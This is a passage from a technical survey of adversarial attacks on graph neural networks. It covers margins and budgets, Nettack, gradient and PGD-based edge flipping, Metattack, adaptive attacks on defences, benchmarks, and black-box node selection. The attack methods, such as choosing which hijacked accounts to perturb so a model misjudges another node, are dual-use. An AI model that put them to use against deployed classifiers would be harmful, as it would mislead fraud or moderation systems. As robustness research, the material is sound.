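# Identifying vulnerable nodes and edges in graph neural networks

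## What makes a node or an edge vulnerable

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each of which joins a pair of nodes. Many kinds of data can be represented this way, such as papers and the citations between them, people and their friendships, or atoms and their bonds. A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for such data. Each node starts with a vector of numbers that describe it, called its features. For a paper, these might record which words occur in the abstract. The network then computes a new vector for each node, called its representation, by repeatedly combining the node's current vector with messages from its neighbours. It uses the final vectors to make predictions.

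A node or edge counts as vulnerable if removing or perturbing it, alone or together with others, changes a prediction or a loss by a large amount. The prediction for a node depends on its neighbours, so changing a few edges can alter the prediction even if the node's own features stay the same. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) gives the example of a fraudster who hijacks some accounts and manipulates them so that a model misjudges another account he does not control. This sensitivity also matters when there is no attacker. Citation databases contain wrong links, users delete friendships, and people who rely on the model may want to know which of these changes would alter its output.

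In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), a two-layer network that used only the features scored 0.559, while a two-layer graph convolutional network that also used the edges scored 0.798. The difference gives an idea of how much the edges matter, but it is an average over many nodes and doesn't show which edges improve the score.

### Message passing and the GCN layer

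Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models fit one scheme, which they called message passing. In round $k$ every neighbour $w$ of a node $v$ sends a message, the node adds the messages up, and an update function combines the sum with the node's current vector:

$$q_v^{(k+1)}=\sum_{w\in N(v)} M_k\big(h_v^{(k)},h_w^{(k)},e_{vw}\big),\qquad h_v^{(k+1)}=U_k\big(h_v^{(k)},q_v^{(k+1)}\big)$$

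$N(v)$ is the set of node $v$'s neighbours, $h_v^{(k)}$ is the node's vector after $k$ rounds, and $e_{vw}$ holds any features of the edge, such as the type of a chemical bond. Every node uses the same message function $M_k$ and update function $U_k$, and training fits any parameters they have. Each round extends a node's reach by one hop, so a network with $L$ layers combines features only from nodes up to $L$ hops away (Bahi, 2026, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*).

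The graph convolutional network (GCN) is the instance that matters most for work on vulnerability. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, defined its layer as

$$H^{(k+1)}=\sigma\big(\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}H^{(k)}W^{(k)}\big)$$

The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes. Adding the identity matrix, $\tilde A=A+I$, gives every node an edge to itself, so that it keeps some of its own information. $\tilde D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees (numbers of edges, self-loops included), $W^{(k)}$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinearity, usually one that sets negative values to zero. For a single node the formula comes to a weighted sum in which the vector of neighbour $u$ enters the sum for $v$ with coefficient

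$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u\,\tilde d_v}}$$

This coefficient, the degree normalization, keeps a node with hundreds of neighbours from getting a far larger sum than a node with two.

Degree normalization also complicates the removal of an edge. In *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) distinguish two effects. The deleted edge no longer carries a message, and the other edges at its two endpoints get larger coefficients because the endpoints' degrees have fallen. For example, if a node has three neighbours, so that $\tilde d=4$, and one of those neighbours also has $\tilde d=4$, the coefficient between them is 0.25. If the node loses one of its other edges, that coefficient rises to $1/\sqrt{12}$, about 0.29.

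The task determines how the network uses the final vectors. In node classification, it turns each node's vector into one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The standard GCN for this task has two layers. In graph classification, each graph has one label, such as whether a molecule inhibits bacterial growth. A readout function first pools all the node vectors into one, regardless of node order, so removing an edge can affect the predicted label of the whole graph. Most of the literature on vulnerable nodes and edges concerns node classification, where the node whose prediction is being studied is called the target node.

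### Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed

Much of the evidence comes from three citation graphs, for which Kipf and Welling cite *Collective Classification in Network Data* (Sen, Namata and colleagues, 2008). Each node is a paper, its features describe the words in it, and its class is its field of research. Kipf and Welling treated each citation as an undirected edge, ignoring which paper cited the other. They trained on 20 labelled papers per class and tested on 1,000 others.

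| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Features | Labelled training nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 1,433 | 140 |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 6 | 3,703 | 120 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 500 | 60 |

The counts vary more between papers than the table shows. *A Binary Classification Social Network Dataset for Graph Machine Learning* (2025) lists Cora with 10,556 edges, nearly double the table's figure, probably because it counts most links once in each direction. *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation* (2018) standardizes the graph and reports 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges. Zügner and colleagues used a related graph, Cora-ML, and kept its largest connected part, which has 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges. An attack allowed to change one per cent of the edges of "Cora" could therefore change 51 edges in one paper and 80 in another.

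The contents have problems too. *Dimensional Reweighting Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) traced the papers in Cora and found that 32 of the nodes are copies of 13 papers. For 1,145 nodes (42.3 per cent), the features include the words of the paper's own class label. A model can classify many of those papers easily from their own text, so their edges presumably matter less than they would in a cleaner graph. Bahi reports that the field now considers the citation graphs too small to tell good models apart. Their small size does help in studying vulnerable edges, because on Cora it is still practical to delete every edge in turn and measure the effect.

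### Margin, budget and the effect of a set

To say how much an alteration matters, one needs a quantity that moves before the predicted class does. The usual choice is the margin. Let $c$ be the class that the model predicts for target $t$ on the unaltered graph $G$, and let $z_{t,k}$ be its score for class $k$. Then

$$m_t(G)=z_{t,c}-\max_{k\neq c} z_{t,k}$$

is the predicted class's lead over the runner-up, and the prediction flips when an alteration pushes it below zero. (Zügner and colleagues put the true class in place of the predicted one, so a node that the model already gets wrong starts below zero.)

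Now alter a set $S$ of nodes or edges and write $G_S$ for the graph that results. The effect of the set is the drop in margin,

$$\Delta_t(S)=m_t(G)-m_t(G_S)$$

and the most damaging alteration is the set that maximizes $\Delta_t(S)$ subject to $|S|\le B$, where the budget $B$ is the largest number of elements that may change at once. The prediction flips exactly when the drop exceeds the margin that was there to begin with. Whether an edge is decisive thus depends both on the edge and on how confident the model was about the target. Where the interest lies in accuracy across many nodes, an increase in loss, $\mathcal L(G_S)-\mathcal L(G)$, takes the place of the drop in margin.

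The definition assigns a number to a set rather than to each edge, so ranking edges requires a separate score for each one. The natural candidate is the leave-one-out effect, $\Delta_t(\{e\})$, measured by deleting edge $e$ and changing nothing else.

A toy model is enough to show what this can and cannot tell. Target $t$ has the value 0 and three neighbours, $a$ with value 3, $b$ with value 1 and $c$ with value −2. The model averages the four values, $t$'s own included, and predicts class 1 if the result is positive. It gets

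$$\frac{0+3+1-2}{4}=0.5$$

and so predicts class 1 with a margin of 0.5 (class 1 scores 0.5 and the alternative scores 0). Deleting an edge here means structural deletion: the neighbour drops out and the average runs over the three values that remain. Zeroing the neighbour's message while still dividing by four, which is message suppression, would give different numbers.

| Edge removed | New score | Change | Prediction |
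|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | – | class 1 |
| $a$ | −0.33 | −0.83 | flips |
| $b$ | 0.33 | −0.17 | class 1 |
| $c$ | 1.33 | +0.83 | class 1 |

Edges $a$ and $c$ cause changes of exactly the same size, and only $a$ flips the prediction. The reason for the tie is easy to find. If $s$ is the average of $n$ values, then removing neighbour $u$ with value $x_u$ changes it by

$$\frac{s-x_u}{n-1}$$

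so what counts is the distance between the neighbour's value and the current average. Both $a$ and $c$ lie 2.5 away from 0.5, on opposite sides. A flip requires something else, namely that the values left over sum to less than zero. They sum to 2 at the start, so only a neighbour with a value above 2 can flip the prediction by leaving.

Ranking edges by the size of the change puts $a$ and $c$ in a tie for first. Ranking them by the drop in margin puts $a$ first and $c$ last, because removing $c$ makes the model more confident. A score based on loss also requires the true class of $t$. If $t$ belongs to the other class, removing $a$ corrects an error, even though both other scores put $a$ at the top. Each ranking is valid for a different question, and a paper that reports "important edges" has used one of them, sometimes without specifying which.

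Because the denominator contains $n-1$, the more neighbours a target has, the less any one of them can affect it. Zügner and colleagues observed something similar in real GCNs, where high-degree nodes are harder to attack, and they set the attack budget for each target to its degree plus two.

### Fixed weights or retrained weights

The toy model has no learned weights, but a real GNN does, and they were trained on the graph being altered. The fixed-model effect is the change in output when the graph changes but the weights don't. The retraining effect is the change in output when the model is retrained on the altered graph. Evasion attacks exploit the fixed-model effect, and poisoning attacks exploit the retraining effect. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) distinguishes them by whether the attacker acts after training (evasion) or before it (poisoning).

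With $\theta_G$ for the weights that training on $G$ produces, the retraining effect splits into two parts:

$$\big[m_t(G;\theta_G)-m_t(G_S;\theta_G)\big]+\big[m_t(G_S;\theta_G)-m_t(G_S;\theta_{G_S})\big]$$

The first bracket is the fixed-model effect, and the second is what the new weights add. The two can differ greatly. In a two-layer GCN, an edge whose endpoints both lie more than two hops from the target $t$ has a fixed-model effect of exactly zero, because the computation for $t$ doesn't involve it. (An edge with one endpoint two hops away still enters the computation through that endpoint's degree.) But if the distant edge touches labelled training nodes, deleting it shifts the weights used for every node in the graph, including $t$.

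Zügner and colleagues argue for studying the effect after retraining. Node classification on a citation graph is normally transductive, meaning that the test nodes and their edges are already in the graph during training and only their labels are missing, so anyone who tampers with the graph also tampers with the training data. This argument holds for the benchmark but is less convincing for a deployed model that scores a changing network with last month's weights. In that case, the fixed-model effect is the relevant one. *GAIM* (2024) studies attacks on fixed models, with the added restriction that the attacker cannot look inside the model.

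Retraining also adds noise. An ordinary GNN trained twice on the same graph can end up with different weights if its random initial weights differ, so a single retraining run mixes this variation with the effect of the missing edge. Zügner and colleagues averaged over ten runs. Chen and colleagues used a simplified GCN whose training loss is convex, so they could compare a single optimum with the edge to a single optimum without it.

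### Removal or insertion, and for whom

Removal tests cover only existing edges, so a prediction that withstands every removal within the budget may still flip when a single edge is added. Attackers can usually add edges as well as remove them. The attack that Zügner and colleagues developed may flip any entry of the adjacency matrix from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. In the toy model, a new edge to a node with value −3 gives $(2-3)/5=-0.2$ and flips the prediction, but no ranking of $a$, $b$ and $c$ could have identified that edge. Possible insertions also far outnumber possible removals. Cora's 2,708 nodes form 3,665,278 pairs, of which 5,429 have an edge, which leaves about 674 possible insertions for every possible removal.

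Altering a node covers more kinds of change than altering an edge. An attacker may change the node's features and leave its edges alone, or remove the node, which deletes all its edges at once. If the node had a training label, removing it also removes the node's term from the loss on retraining, as Chen and colleagues note.

Results also depend on which nodes' predictions are measured. The attack by Zügner and colleagues is targeted, in the terminology of *Deep Learning on Graphs* (2018), because it aims to make the model misclassify one chosen node. Chen and colleagues measure the change in total loss over a set of validation nodes. An edge that pushes five nodes towards the right class and five others towards the wrong one can leave that total almost unchanged, even if it determines the prediction for each of the ten. A low score for the whole graph is therefore weak evidence that an edge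 is harmless to a particular node.

The node that suffers an error may not be the node that causes it. Zügner and colleagues use "target nodes" for those the attacker wants the model to misclassify and "attacker nodes" for those the attacker can manipulate. They call an attack direct if the two coincide, and an influencer attack if the target is not among the attacker nodes. In the toy model, $t$ suffers the error and $a$ causes it. *GAIM* scores nodes as causes, by how far a perturbation of each one spreads to others. A list of nodes with small margins instead shows which predictions could easily go wrong. Someone deciding which accounts to protect from hijacking therefore needs a list of causes rather than small margins.

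### The cost of exact search

With all this settled, the most damaging set of removals is perfectly well defined, and in principle one can find it by trying every set. On Cora, single edges take 5,429 tests. Pairs take

$$\binom{5429}{2}=14{,}734{,}306$$

tests, and triples about 26.7 billion. Suppose a test with fixed weights takes a millisecond. Then the single edges take about five seconds, the pairs four hours and the triples 308 days. If each test requires retraining, and retraining takes one second, the single edges already need an hour and a half and the pairs 170 days. PubMed, with its 44,338 edges, has 983 million pairs. And these figures are for removals only; allow insertions, and the number of possible two-edge changes on Cora is about 6.7 trillion.

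With fixed weights and a single target, the search can ignore edges far from the target. It can't ignore them if the model is retrained. When Chen and colleagues checked their estimates against real retraining on three larger graphs, testing even every single-edge removal would have taken too much computation, so they tested a random 10,000 edges on each. Zügner and colleagues found the exact problem intractable even after replacing the GCN with a linear model. Practical methods therefore approximate. They may build the set one element at a time or estimate the change in output instead of computing it, and some rank nodes without running the model.

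The approximation that needs the least computation is to test every edge once and remove the ones that rank highest. With a budget of two in the toy model, ranking by the size of the change selects $a$ and $c$. Removing both leaves $t$ with its original score, $(0+1)/2=0.5$, because the two largest single effects cancel completely. Ranking by the drop in margin selects $a$ and $b$, which is the best pair, and the score falls to −1. The combined drop is 1.5, although the drops measured separately add up to only 1.0. Removing $b$ lowers the score by 0.17 while $a$ is in place and by 0.67 after $a$ is removed. This is a mild case of masking, in which one element hides the effect of another.

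## Searching for the edge changes that flip a prediction

Most practical methods for finding a small, damaging set of edge changes come from research on adversarial attacks. An attack algorithm takes a graph, a model and a budget (the maximum number of changes), and returns a list of edges to add or remove. People who only want to know which edges a prediction depends on can use the same list. If the changes flip the prediction, it is fragile. A failed attack is only weak evidence that the prediction is robust, because the algorithm tried only some of the possible changes. Ruling out all of them requires a certificate, which is a proof that no set of changes within the budget flips the prediction.

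### Nettack

Zügner and colleagues named their 2018 attack Nettack. The problem they set out to solve has two levels: for every candidate graph, train a GCN on it, then measure the target's margin. Nettack avoids the repeated training by searching on a surrogate model, a simpler model that stands in for the real one. The surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the nonlinearity between the layers. The two weight matrices then merge into a single matrix $W$, and the class scores of all nodes are

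$$\hat A^2XW,\qquad \hat A=\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}$$

where $X$ holds the node features. Training fits $W$ once, on the unaltered graph. From then on $C=XW$ is a fixed table with one row per node and one column per class, and the target's scores are a weighted sum of its rows. The weights are the entries in the target's row of $\hat A^2$. Changing an edge alters those weights and nothing else.

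Nettack gives every candidate edge $e$, whether or not it exists yet, the score

$$s(e)=\max_{c\neq c_0}\,[\hat A_e^2C]_{t,c}-[\hat A_e^2C]_{t,c_0}$$

Here $\hat A_e$ is the normalized matrix after flipping $e$, and $c_0$ is the target's original class. The score is the negative of the surrogate's margin, so a positive value means the surrogate now misclassifies the target. Recomputing the score from scratch for thousands of candidates would be slow, so Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry in the target's row of $\hat A^2$ in constant time. They could do this because one flip changes only two degrees and the row is zero beyond two hops. The resulting score is exact for the surrogate and includes the change in degree normalization, so removing an edge in Nettack is a structural deletion.

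Nettack searches greedily. It flips the edge with the highest score, recomputes the scores on the new graph, and repeats until it has used up the budget. Without recomputing, it would miss edges like $b$ in the toy model, whose removal does more damage after $a$ is gone. A greedy search still can't undo an early choice, so it can overlook two edges whose flips do little damage separately but a lot together. Nettack can also change node features. The surrogate is linear in $X$, so for a fixed rival class, the gradient gives the exact effect of each feature change. At each step, Nettack makes either the best edge change or the best feature change, whichever scores higher.

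Two rules keep the changes unnoticeable. To preserve the degree distribution, Nettack fits a power law to the node degrees before and after a flip and allows the flip only if a likelihood-ratio statistic stays below about 0.004. This threshold is so strict that two samples from the same power law would fail the test 95 per cent of the time. The second rule allows a new word in a paper's features only if the word often occurs together with words the paper already has. Without this rule, the attack added "david" to papers on neural networks. Both rules help an attacker stay hidden, but they limit a search for vulnerable edges because they can exclude a damaging edge just for looking unusual.

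Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on 40 correctly classified targets in each of five data splits, and retrained a GCN on every altered graph. The share of targets still classified correctly fell from 0.90 to 0.01 on Cora-ML and from 0.88 to 0.02 on CiteSeer. Adding random edges to nodes of other classes lowered it to 0.61 and 0.60. When Nettack could change only five neighbours of the target and not the target itself, 0.67 of the Cora-ML targets were still classified correctly. Nettack's budget was the target's degree plus two, so a target with three neighbours could lose all three and gain two new ones. The results are therefore weak evidence about any single edge, but they do show that edge changes chosen using a linear model trained before the attack usually still work on a retrained nonlinear model.

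### The gradient with respect to the adjacency matrix

A faster approach treats each entry $A_{ij}$ of the adjacency matrix as a real number and differentiates the loss with respect to it. One backward pass then scores every pair of nodes. A positive gradient where there is no edge suggests that inserting one would raise the loss, and a negative gradient at an existing edge suggests that deleting it would. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) describes the Fast Gradient Attack (FGA) as flipping the edges for which the gradient indicates the largest increase in loss.

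A gradient measures the slope at an edge weight of 0 or 1, but a flip changes the weight from one to the other. The toy model shows the resulting error. If each edge has a weight, the score $s$ is a weighted average of the $n=4$ values, and its slope with respect to the weight of the edge to $u$ is $(x_u-s)/n$. Deleting the edge actually changes the score by $(s-x_u)/(n-1)$, and inserting it changes the score by $(x_u-s)/(n+1)$.

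| Flip | Change predicted by the gradient | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the edge to $a$ (value 3) | −0.625 | −0.833 |
| Insert an edge to a node with value −3 | −0.875 | −0.700 |

The gradient underrates the deletion and overrates the insertion, and so it puts the two in the wrong order.

With GCN normalization even the sign can be wrong. Take a single layer without learned weights, and a target with value 0 and $\tilde d=2$ whose one neighbour has value 2 and $\tilde d=4$. The target's score is $2/\sqrt 8\approx0.707$. Now consider a new edge to an isolated node with value 0.3. The slope at weight 0 is +0.035, which predicts a higher score. The completed edge gives

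$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{12}}+\frac{0.3}{\sqrt 6}\approx0.700$$

which is lower. The isolated node starts with $\tilde d=1$ and therefore a large coefficient, but the edge itself doubles that degree on its way from 0 to 1.

Zügner and colleagues plotted gradients against actual changes in loss and found both kinds of error, including wrong signs. How much these errors weaken an attack depends on the graph. On Cora-ML, their gradient-based baseline left 3% of the targets correctly classified, compared with 1% for Nettack. On PolBlogs, a much denser network of political blogs, the baseline left 41% correctly classified, compared with 6% for Nettack.

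### Optimizing many edges at once

Projected gradient descent (PGD) also uses gradients, but it takes many small steps and chooses which edges to flip only at the end. It gives every pair of nodes a probability $p_{ij}$ of being flipped. During the search, a missing edge has weight $p_{ij}$ and an existing edge has weight $1-p_{ij}$. Each iteration moves all the probabilities in the direction that raises the attack loss, then projects them to the nearest values within the budget, $\sum p_{ij}\le B$. For example, if a step leaves three candidates at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 and the budget is 1, the projection changes them to 0.6, 0.4 and 0. After the last iteration, the algorithm draws several sets of flips from the probabilities and keeps the most damaging set that fits the budget.

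The optimizer updates all the probabilities at once, so it can raise two edges that work only as a pair, which a greedy search can't do. The drawback is a relaxation gap, because the optimizer evaluates the model on fractional edges, which no real graph has. A high final $p_{ij}$ means that the flip is useful at that budget alongside the others that the optimizer favours. The flip may not have a large leave-one-out effect, so the probabilities are not a ranking of individual edges.

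PGD stores a number for every pair of nodes, which limits it to small graphs. On PubMed, which has under 20,000 nodes, such an attack needs about 20 GB of memory. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) removed this limit with projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which works on a random block of pairs at a time. After each gradient step and projection, it keeps the pairs with nonzero probability and replaces the rest with new random pairs. Later it stops replacing pairs and fine-tunes those that remain. Memory grows with the size of the block instead of the square of the number of nodes. This let Geisler and colleagues attack single targets in a graph of 111 million nodes and whole test sets in a graph of 2.4 million products. In the product graph, changing about 2 per cent of the edges pushed accuracy below 60 per cent, the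 level of a model that ignores edges.

PR-BCD never evaluates most of the possible edges on a large graph, yet it still works. This suggests that damaging insertions are plentiful and that the attack returns a sample of them. Joint optimization is not always stronger than greedy search. With a budget of 10 per cent of the edges on Cora-ML, an ordinary GCN's accuracy fell from 0.827 to 0.645 under PR-BCD and to 0.622 under a greedy version of the same block search. For single targets, Mujkanovic and colleagues got their best results from greedy brute force, which tries every flip on the real model at each step.

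### Metattack

The methods so far choose edges with the weights held fixed. Metattack, which Zügner and Günnemann published in 2019, aims at the retraining effect directly. According to *Deep Learning on Graphs*, they were also the first to study attacks on a model's overall performance rather than on a chosen target. Training is a sequence of steps $\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta_k;A)$, and every step depends on the adjacency matrix. Metattack differentiates through the whole sequence:

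$$\frac{d\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}}{dA}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial A}+\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial\theta_K}\,\frac{d\theta_K}{dA}$$

The first term is the fixed-model gradient. The second measures an edge's effect through the weights after $K$ training steps. Influence functions estimate this effect without differentiating through training. Metattack then flips edges greedily. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that such attacks almost always did more damage after retraining than edges taken from a fixed-model attack, and that running PGD on the same gradient often did even more. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) combines that idea with PR-BCD's blocks to scale to larger graphs.

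### Trying every single edge

When only one edge may change, no approximation is necessary. In *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a two-layer GCN and kept its weights fixed. For each node, they tried inserting or deleting every possible edge at that node, one at a time, and recorded whether the node's predicted class changed. (They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who wrote *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements*.)

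| Graph | Flipped by one insertion | Flipped by one deletion | Flipped by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.57% | 14.26% | 79.57% |
| CiteSeer | 84.66% | 13.77% | 84.66% |

The last column equals the first, so an insertion could flip every prediction that a deletion could. On their version of Cora, with 2,485 nodes, adding one edge could flip about 1,977 predictions, while deleting one could flip only about 354 of them. The other 1,623 or so would pass a leave-one-out test on their own edges. No ranking of existing edges can reveal that weakness, because the edge that flips the prediction isn't in the graph.

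Part of the gap comes from the far larger number of possible insertions. Chen and colleagues also explain it using the breakdown point, a term from robust statistics for the smallest fraction of bad inputs that can push an average arbitrarily far. A weighted mean over $n$ values has a breakdown point of $1/(n+1)$, the lowest possible, because a single inserted value can be arbitrarily extreme, whereas a deletion can only remove an existing value. This is an idealization, since real features aren't infinite, but a milder asymmetry remains. A paper's neighbours mostly belong to its own class, so if one is removed, the rest still support the prediction, but an inserted neighbour can come from any class.

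The experiment covers only edges at the target. Deleting an edge between two of the target's neighbours might flip more predictions, so both percentages are lower bounds on the share of predictions that changing one edge anywhere in the graph can flip. They also come from a single architecture with the model held fixed, and they count any change of class, including changes that correct an error.

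### Which targets flip easily

A target's prediction is easier to flip when its margin or its degree is low, as in the toy model. Zügner and colleagues found only a slight difference by degree. After their attack, 0.3% of targets with up to five neighbours were still classified correctly, compared with 5% of those with a hundred or more. But they gave higher-degree targets a larger budget, which hid most of the effect. Mujkanovic and colleagues measured the budget needed to flip each target and found that it was usually proportional to degree.

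Neighbour similarity is a third predictor. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) marks two groups of nodes for extra protection: those with few neighbours, and those whose features have a low average cosine similarity to their neighbours' features. Both thresholds adapt to the graph. For degree, the cut-off is the mean minus $H$ standard deviations, where $H$ is the average similarity across all edges. The paper takes both criteria from earlier work, so its use of them is not independent evidence. Low similarity could plausibly make a node easier to flip, because a target with dissimilar neighbours probably already has a small margin. But nodes with similar neighbours are not always safe. In the single-edge experiment on Cora, one edge flipped a node with degree 12 even though every node within two hops shared its class.

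An attack with one budget for a whole test set can flip only some of the predictions, and its loss function determines which nodes it targets. Geisler and colleagues showed that with the usual loss, cross-entropy, the attack uses much of its budget on nodes that the model already gets wrong. Cross-entropy is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the true class, and its slope with respect to the true class's score has size $1-p$. This is 0.95 for a misclassified node with $p=0.05$, but 0.4 for a node with $p=0.6$. Geisler and colleagues proposed $\tanh(-m)$ instead, where $m$ is the margin. Its slope has size 1 at a margin of zero and only 0.07 at a margin of 2 or −2, so the attack concentrates on nodes near the decision boundary. A simpler fix is to leave misclassified nodes out of the cross-entropy, which on PubMed doubled the drop in accuracy that a greedy gradient attack achieved.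 Such an attack can return quite different edges under a different loss, even with the same graph, model and budget.

### Defences and adaptive attacks

By 2022 there were dozens of GNNs designed to resist these attacks. Many relied on a pattern in the edges that one attack had produced. Jaccard-GCN, for example, deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features before training, because earlier attacks tended to insert such edges. An attacker who knows this can restrict the search to pairs of nodes with similar features. An attack designed around a defence is called adaptive.

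Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 defences, picked seven before running any experiments, and designed adaptive attacks for each. They measured robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against attack budget. The adaptive attacks reduced that area by 40 per cent on average compared with attacks computed on an ordinary GCN and transferred to the defended model. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN under the strongest attacks on the whole test set. SVD-GCN, which replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, did worst. Its accuracy on Cora-ML fell below 24 per cent with 2 per cent of the edges changed. Some defences were easy to break. Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour of work, and SVD-GCN took three days.

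The damaging edges also differed from model to model. Adding edges to high-degree nodes worked especially well against SVD-GCN, while deleting edges was disproportionately useful against GNNGuard, which gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes, and two other defences. Insertions may therefore dominate less in models that filter a node's neighbours than they did in the single-edge experiment, and a list of vulnerable edges found on one model may not hold for another.

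### Attack results from 2025 and 2026

Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent comparison, *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, with more than 453,000 experiments. They tuned each model on validation data before attacking it and used 50 correctly classified targets per run: ten each with the highest degree, lowest degree, highest margin and lowest margin, and ten chosen at random. The table gives the percentage of targets whose predicted class flipped after one edge change, for a GCN with fixed weights.

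| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack (2018) | 29.6 | 28.1 | 33.7 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| FGA (2018) | 27.9 | 25.5 | 35.6 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| PR-BCD (2021) | 32.1 | 34.5 | 29.6 | 69.9 | 58.0 |
| GOttack (2025) | 28.5 | 25.6 | 35.9 | 13.3 | 23.5 |
| Simple baseline | 13.2 | 15.2 | 10.9 | 24.9 | 21.9 |

GOttack, the newest of these methods, narrows the search to groups of nodes that occupy equivalent positions in the graph. On the citation graphs, it does about as well as Nettack, which is seven years older. On Squirrel and Chameleon, where linked nodes tend to belong to different classes, Nettack does far worse than the baseline, which picks edges from degrees and features without using gradients. PR-BCD flips the predictions for more than half of the targets on these two graphs. Squirrel's nodes have dozens of neighbours on average, so low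 degree can't fully explain why a graph is easy to attack.

The figure of about 30 per cent for Cora is well below the 79.57 per cent that Chen and colleagues found. This may be partly because Ngo and colleagues deliberately included high-degree and high-margin targets and tuned their models. They also had each attack choose its one edge using a surrogate model, whereas Chen and colleagues tried every edge on the model itself. An attack that picks the wrong edge counts as a failure even if another edge would have flipped the prediction, so the lower figure probably understates how many targets can be flipped by changing one edge.

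Attack success depended heavily on which nodes were targeted. On the citation graphs, the attacks caused undefended models to misclassify only 5 to 28 per cent of the high-degree targets after retraining. Most earlier studies copied Nettack's selection of ten high-margin, ten low-margin and twenty random nodes, which includes few high-degree nodes. Ngo and colleagues conclude that this made attacks look stronger than they are. Their own results for defended models may make attacks look weaker than they are, because the benchmark did not cover attacks tailored to each defence. GNNGuard held one-edge evasion attacks to an average success rate of 5.01 per cent on the citation graphs. On Chameleon, the rate was zero because GNNGuard had removed every edge in the graph.

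Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, turned from edges to features and solved a simplified version of the problem exactly. They take a GCN with $L$ layers and no nonlinearities, and ask which change $\Delta X$ to the features, with total squared size $\gamma$, shifts the outputs of all nodes the most. The shift is $\hat A^L\,\Delta X\,W$, and the best change is

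$$\Delta X^\star=\sqrt{\gamma}\;\frac{\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf 1}{\lVert\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf 1\rVert}\;w_1^\top$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. The column vector depends only on the graph and determines how much each node changes. The row vector $w_1^\top$ depends only on the weights and determines which features change: $w_1$ is the direction in feature space that $W$ amplifies most. This factorization is the separation principle. The graph part follows from a short calculation, $\hat A\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf 1=\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf 1$, which means that a perturbation of this shape passes through every layer without shrinking, while any other shape shrinks or at best keeps its size.

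Each node's share is proportional to $\sqrt{\tilde d}$, so a node with $\tilde d=16$ gets twice the perturbation of a node with $\tilde d=4$. The degree here is that of the node whose features change, not that of the target, so this is consistent with the finding that high-degree nodes are hard to flip. Changing the features of a node with many neighbours is also an effective way to disrupt the predictions for other nodes.

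Mafi and colleagues report that the resulting attack beat Nettack in every targeted comparison on Cora and CiteSeer and ran up to about 70 times faster. The theorem covers only how to maximize the total shift in outputs, which need not flip any particular prediction. It also assumes that features can change by any amount, whereas a word in Cora or CiteSeer is either present or absent. It gives no score to edges, but dividing the perturbation among nodes requires only their degrees, much as random-walk scores rank nodes from the graph alone.

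## Choosing which nodes to perturb from the graph alone

An attacker who has hijacked a few accounts on a social network can often see who follows whom, but not the platform's model. In *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, Ma, Ding and Mei (2020) studied which nodes such an attacker should perturb. The attacker knows the edges but can't see the model's weights or predictions, which rules out gradient attacks on the model. The attack changes node features after training, so it exploits the fixed-model effect.

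The attacker may perturb at most $r$ nodes, none with a degree above $m$, because high-degree nodes such as celebrity accounts are hard to hijack. In the experiments, $r$ was 1 per cent of the nodes, or 27 nodes on Cora. The attacker adds the same noise vector $\epsilon$ to the features of every chosen node. A real attacker might tailor the noise to each node, but with one vector the methods differ only in which nodes they choose.

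### The random-walk column sum

At each step, a random walk on the graph can stay at its current node or move to any one of that node's neighbours, each with equal probability. If $d_i$ is the number of node $i$'s neighbours plus one, the matrix $M$ of these probabilities has $M_{ij}=1/d_i$ when $j$ is $i$ itself or one of its neighbours, and 0 otherwise. $[M^L]_{ji}$ is the probability that a walk from $j$ is at $i$ after $L$ steps. It is also the weight of $i$'s features in the output for $j$ in an $L$-layer GCN that takes plain averages and has no nonlinearities.

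Ma and colleagues used this link to estimate how much the loss rises when the attacker perturbs node $i$. Their loss adds up, over all targets $j$, the highest class score minus the score of the true class $y_j$:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_j\Big(\max_k H_{jk}-H_{jy_j}\Big)$$

By the chain rule, adding $\epsilon$ to the features $X_i$ changes the loss, to first order, by

$$\sum_j (a^j)^\top\,\frac{\partial H_j}{\partial X_i}\,\epsilon,\qquad a^j=\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial H_j}$$

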